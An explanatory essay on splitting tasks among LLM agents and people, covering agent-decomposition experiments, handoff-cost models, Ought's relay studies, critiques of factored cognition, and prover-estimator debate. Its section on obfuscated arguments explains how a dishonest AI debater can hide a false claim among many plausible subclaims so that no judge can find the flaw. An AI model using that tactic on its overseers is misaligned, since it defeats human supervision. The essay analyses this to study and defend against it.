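If splitting a problem loses information, a designer might prefer to split it less. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (Santos, 2026) tested this on value-added tax for sales between countries. The task has five parts: classify the goods, decide which country's rules apply, look up the rate, check for exemptions, and decide whether the customer must account for the tax instead of the seller. Santos changed only how many workers shared the five parts, keeping the model, tools and checks the same. Each arrangement handled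 40 invented cases five times.

A single worker got 72% of the runs right, five narrow workers got 77%, and the two arrangements in between each got 83%. Workers that handled many parts of the task tended to go wrong early, when deciding on the country, while the five narrow workers tended to go wrong at the final decision, which depends on all the earlier ones.

With 40 cases, these differences are weak evidence. The gap between 83% and 77% did not meet the standard Santos had set in advance. A single agent without a coordinating program came within 6.5 points of the best arrangement when given the same number of tokens, and that difference could be due to chance. The faults Santos deliberately introduced are more informative. Timeouts and tool failures did little damage. The single worker even scored 16 points higher when a fault forced it to restart than when nothing went wrong, so a second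 attempt may help more than any division of the work. But one false record in the correct format made every arrangement perform worse, especially the most finely divided ones, where a worker that sees only the record has little else to compare it with.

### What a handover costs

Researchers disagree about whether dividing work among agents should help at all. A summary can't contain more information about a task than the text it summarizes, so an agent that uses all its context perfectly should do at least as well as a chain of agents that pass summaries to each other. But real models make more mistakes as their context grows. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) models both effects together and predicts when one outweighs the other.

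Let $\varepsilon(c)$ be the chance that a step fails when the agent has $c$ tokens of context. The loss at that step is $g(c) = -\ln(1-\varepsilon(c))$, a unit chosen so that losses add up where success probabilities would multiply. If the task description takes $c_0$ tokens and every step adds $k$ more, one agent working through $L$ steps has a total loss of

$$\sum_{t=1}^{L} g(c_0 + kt).$$

In a chain of agents, this count restarts with each new agent. Every agent after the first also reads a summary of $s$ tokens, and every handover adds a fixed loss $h$ for omissions and errors in the summary. If steps fail independently for a given amount of context, the chance of getting every step right is $e^{-\text{total loss}}$.

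Anchan and Sen's running example is an agent that checks a ledger one transaction at a time. The description takes 1,000 tokens, each transaction adds 400, a summary takes 300, and a handover loses about 2% of the chance of success. The single agent's error rate per step rises from about 1% at the start to 19% by the hundredth transaction. These illustrative values give the following chances of a perfect run:

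| Transactions | One agent | A new agent every 5 steps | A new agent every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 84% | 85% | 75% |
| 20 | 57% | 71% | 56% |
| 50 | 6% | 41% | 22% |
| 100 | 0.002% | 16% | 5% |

Using a new agent at every step is the worst choice for 10 transactions, because the nine handovers cause more errors than the shorter context prevents. For 100 transactions, it works much better than a single agent, but changing agents every five steps works better still. MAKER could use a new call for every move because its handovers lost no information.

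The model has passed one real test. On a ledger task, Anchan and Sen measured how a single agent's accuracy fell as its context grew and how much each handover reduced accuracy. From these measurements they predicted that agents handling five steps each would outperform a single agent on tasks longer than 10 steps. The divided system did better at 20, 50 and 100 steps, with a success rate within 9 percentage points of the prediction at all three lengths. They tested nothing shorter than 20 steps, so they haven't confirmed the 10-step crossover, and the result covers only one language model on one task.

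Division therefore tends to help when a task is long and a short note can include everything the next agent needs. It hurts when the task is short, or when a late decision depends on details that nobody knew to put in the note. Results also depend on who designs the division. Anchan and Sen cite an earlier comparison in which six automatic frameworks for dividing work did worse in almost every case than sampling one model several times and voting. In the same comparison, a division designed by an expert raised GPT-5's score on one task from 57.0 to 96.5.

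### Solving problems in ten-minute turns

A ledger is already divided into transactions. The case for factored cognition depends on people or models being able to divide hard problems too, and Ought tested whether people can.

*Solving Math Problems by Relay* (Goldhaber and Evans) describes a relay run in late 2018 on problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that need both an insight and a working program. Each player worked for ten minutes, then passed the code and a shared document of notes to someone who had not seen the problem. The 103 volunteers started 40 problems, worked on them for 48 hours in total and solved four. They spent an average of 72 minutes on each problem, while one player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes.

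The longest chain had 41 players. They made real progress, but one line of the code set a digit to the wrong starting value, and nobody had fixed it by the end of the chain. To find the error, someone had to understand both the problem and the program, which was hard to do in ten minutes. Another participant recalled opening ten pages of notes with no clear next step and spending the whole turn reading. The same participant did well when an earlier player had left a job that required no knowledge of the larger problem, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers, but finding such a job was the difficult part.

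Goldhaber and Evans draw only modest conclusions. The players had no practice at dividing problems, most problems got few turns, and nobody ran a proper comparison with people working alone. A relay is also a harsh test, because the whole problem passes from one player to the next instead of being split into a tree of separate questions.

Ought (2020) tested a tree for judging arguments instead of solving problems. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and made a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false. The expert built an argument for the claim from subclaims and short quotations, and a second expert added quotations against it. Other participants each judged one step without seeing the rest. The system accepted a claim only if the judges accepted every step.

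Participants could only guess without an argument. With two levels of argument, the system classified 69% of 49 claims correctly, but only after the researchers chose the best settings for combining the judgments. Under another reasonable setting, it accepted 9 of the 25 false claims and rejected 12 of the 24 true ones.

In eight of those nine false acceptances, the judges did not notice that key evidence was missing. One claim was that Ebert was glad that a film's political statement was reaching the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims established that he discussed the film's politics and that he was excited to see it spread despite the ban, but he was excited about its artistic treatment of history. The subclaims therefore did not imply the claim. The second expert could not point this out because the rules allowed only quotations, and a quotation cannot show that something is absent.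 Models would judge such steps better today, but even a capable judge who sees only part of a text can miss context in the rest.

### Whether dividing the problem is the hard part

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that these results were predictable, because anyone who has worked at a company with more than a dozen people has seen how badly people divide intellectual work, even when everybody means well. In Wentworth's example, a business owner knows what a contract should achieve and a lawyer knows contract law, but together they usually produce a worse contract than an owner who also knows the law. This remains true although people have had centuries and strong financial reasons to solve the problem. Wentworth thinks the ability to coordinate people and define good interfaces between them is scarce, and that adding more workers does not supply it. Wentworth called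 the piece a deliberately one-sided rant.

One critic replied that companies support the opposite conclusion, since groups achieve things that no individual can. Wentworth agreed that some problems divide well, and gave assembly lines and competitive markets as examples. But a company also spends far more hours than an individual, and some of its employees understand large parts of the work. Factored cognition requires dividing the work so that nobody has to understand large parts of it. The division must also work at every level, so the approach fails if even one important subproblem can't be divided.

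Another critic thought the comparison with companies was unfair because economists attribute much of companies' inefficiency to employees' differing interests, whereas copies of one model could all have the same goal. Wentworth had worked at startups where about 20 people shared a goal and still had plenty of coordination problems. Large trees of copies may also have a problem that doesn't depend on motives. If each level passes up the answers that seem most convincing, the answers that reach the top have been selected repeatedly for being convincing rather than correct.

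A third reply was that copies are cheap, so a system could devote 99% of its labor to organizing, checking and rewriting notes, which no company could afford. This seems the best reply, and Ought's relay, with its ten-minute turns, provides little evidence about it. But somebody still has to work out how to organize the copies, and Wentworth expected that to be about as hard as the original problem.

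An engineer who shared Wentworth's doubts argued more concretely that the parts of a design depend on each other in ways nobody knows when the work is divided. Ten engineers can design a better device than one, but they have to explain things to each other constantly, because the best fix for a problem with a laser may be a different algorithm or a change to a requirement that turned out to be wrong. If they were replaced by a hundred people who each had a tenth of the time, the project would fail.

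Neither side has shown how many important problems can be divided. The evidence on models is better for tasks that someone already knows how to divide, and Wentworth does not dispute those cases.

### An argument with a flaw that nobody can find

Dividing a problem can also help someone who wants to deceive. Beth Barnes described this in 2020 as the problem of obfuscated arguments. It arises in debate, a proposed method for supervising AI systems on questions too hard for a human judge. One system makes a claim and splits it into subclaims. Its opponent disputes one of them, the first system splits that one, and they repeat this until the remaining claim is small enough for the judge to check.

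*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) uses prime numbers to show what can go wrong. A quick test can show that a number is not prime without finding any of its factors. But there is no known efficient way for an ordinary computer to find the factors of a number with hundreds of digits that is the product of two large primes. A dishonest debater can claim that such a number is prime and divide the possible factors into a million ranges, with a subclaim for each range that it contains no factor. Both debaters know from the quick test that the number is not prime, but neither can say which subclaim is wrong.

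Suppose someone claims that 8,633 is prime and splits the numbers from 2 to 92 into nine ranges, with a subclaim for each that it contains no factor of 8,633. These ranges are enough because a composite number must have a prime factor no greater than its square root, which here is about 92.9. Since 8,633 is 89 × 97, only the subclaim for the range containing 89 is false. Anyone can find this false subclaim by division, but nobody could do the same for a number with enough digits.

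If the smallest factor is equally likely to lie in any of the million ranges, each subclaim is 99.9999% likely to be true. A judge who examines a few will find them all sound, yet the conclusion is certainly false. This is consistent with the composition rule, because a million error probabilities of one in a million add up to 1, and there is then no guarantee under the rule. A long argument can therefore be worthless even though each step, taken alone, deserves confidence. Obfuscated arguments also appeared, unplanned, in earlier experiments with debates.

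### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues no longer require the second debater to find the flaw. They call the first debater the prover and the second the estimator.

1. The prover answers the question, and the estimator gives a probability for the answer.
2. The prover splits the claim into a few subclaims, and the estimator assigns probabilities to them. These may be linked, as in "one of these ten is false, and I can't tell which".
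3. The prover picks one subclaim and must say whether the estimator's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
4. The prover splits that subclaim in turn, and the procedure repeats. In the last round a human judgment settles the remaining claim.
5. In each round, the prover earns a reward for correctly predicting which way the estimator was wrong, in proportion to the size of the error, and loses as much for a wrong prediction. The stakes rise from round to round.

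In the example of the false claim about the prime number, with ten ranges, the estimator gives each subclaim a 90% chance of being true. If the prover picks a subclaim at random and says that 90% is too low, it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten, when the subclaim is true, and loses 0.9 once in ten, when it is false. The prover's average gain is $0.9 \times 0.1 - 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0$. To do better, it would have to know where the factor is. The estimator can therefore win by stating its uncertainty honestly.

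This protection against a dishonest prover holds on average over the questions, and it needs no assumption about how the prover divides them. An honest prover, however, needs two further conditions to win. It must be able to answer every subclaim in its own argument correctly, and the argument must be stable. Suppose the answer to each subclaim changes with probability at most $\epsilon$. The argument is $\rho$-stable if, however those changes are linked,

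$$\Pr[\text{the conclusion changes}] \le \rho\,\epsilon.$$

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a claim that most studies of a drug found it effective. If two thirds found it effective, a quarter of those favorable studies would have to be wrong to remove the majority, so $\rho$ is 4 however many studies there are. An argument that needs all of its $q$ subclaims to be true is much less stable. If exactly one subclaim fails, and each is equally likely to be the one, then each fails with probability $1/q$ but the conclusion always fails. Here $\rho = q$, and the inequality is the union bound again.

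The condition matters because the guaranteed reward for an honest prover shrinks as arguments get less stable. Over $d$ rounds it is at least $1/\rho^{\,d+1}$. A chain of a million steps that must all be right can be halved 20 times, with $\rho = 2$ each time, so the guarantee is about one part in two million, which is too weak a training signal to be useful in practice. An unstable but correct argument loses because the protocol can't distinguish it from an obfuscated one. Rejecting a correct argument is safer than accepting an obfuscated one, but it rules out most of the reasoning in the loan pipeline or a mathematical proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using machine-checked Lean proofs for exact subclaims and debate for claims that rest on a lot of uncertain evidence.

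Their result is a theorem about what debaters could do, not an experiment with models. The bound on the estimator's computation contains a factor of $2^{3q}$, which is about a billion for ten subclaims, so the method needs very few subclaims per round. The proof constructs a good estimator by a procedure that nobody could run, since it would need to know the true answers. It is an open question whether ordinary training would find one. An early version of the main theorem was wrong because of a mistake in the definition of stability, which the paper's last three authors found and corrected.

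### Readable parts and unreadable wholes

Obfuscated arguments are also a problem for people who want to build systems from readable steps. A person can understand any of the million subclaims about factors and still not know whether the argument works. The same thing can happen in a pipeline without any intent to deceive. An employee can check each of the bank's 60% forecasts against its files and approve both without learning whether they fit together.

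People routinely depend on systems that nobody fully understands. No single person knows how to make every part of a car, and no programmer has read all the code in a large operating system. Factories and software projects still produce things that mostly work, using parts whose makers know little about each other.

They manage this partly because someone has worked out how the parts fit. Suppose ten metal plates, each 10 mm thick with a tolerance of 0.1 mm, must fit into a slot 100.5 mm wide. Even if every plate passes inspection, the stack can be up to 101 mm thick. An engineer who adds up the tolerances discovers this before production and tightens them or widens the slot. This calculation checks the third premise of the composition rule. It works because thickness is a number and engineers know how thicknesses combine, but nobody has a comparable calculation for a chain of summaries.

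Much of the remaining evidence that parts work together comes from experience. A factory builds the same car many thousands of times, and drivers discover the faults that the engineers missed. Large software projects test the assembled program, collect crash reports, and employ people who know several modules well enough to trace a fault from one to another. The relay's 41 players had nobody in that role. A bank that runs one fixed pipeline on thousands of accounts can also learn from the pipeline's failures. If an agent divides the work differently for every request, its users have no such record, because each division may run only once.
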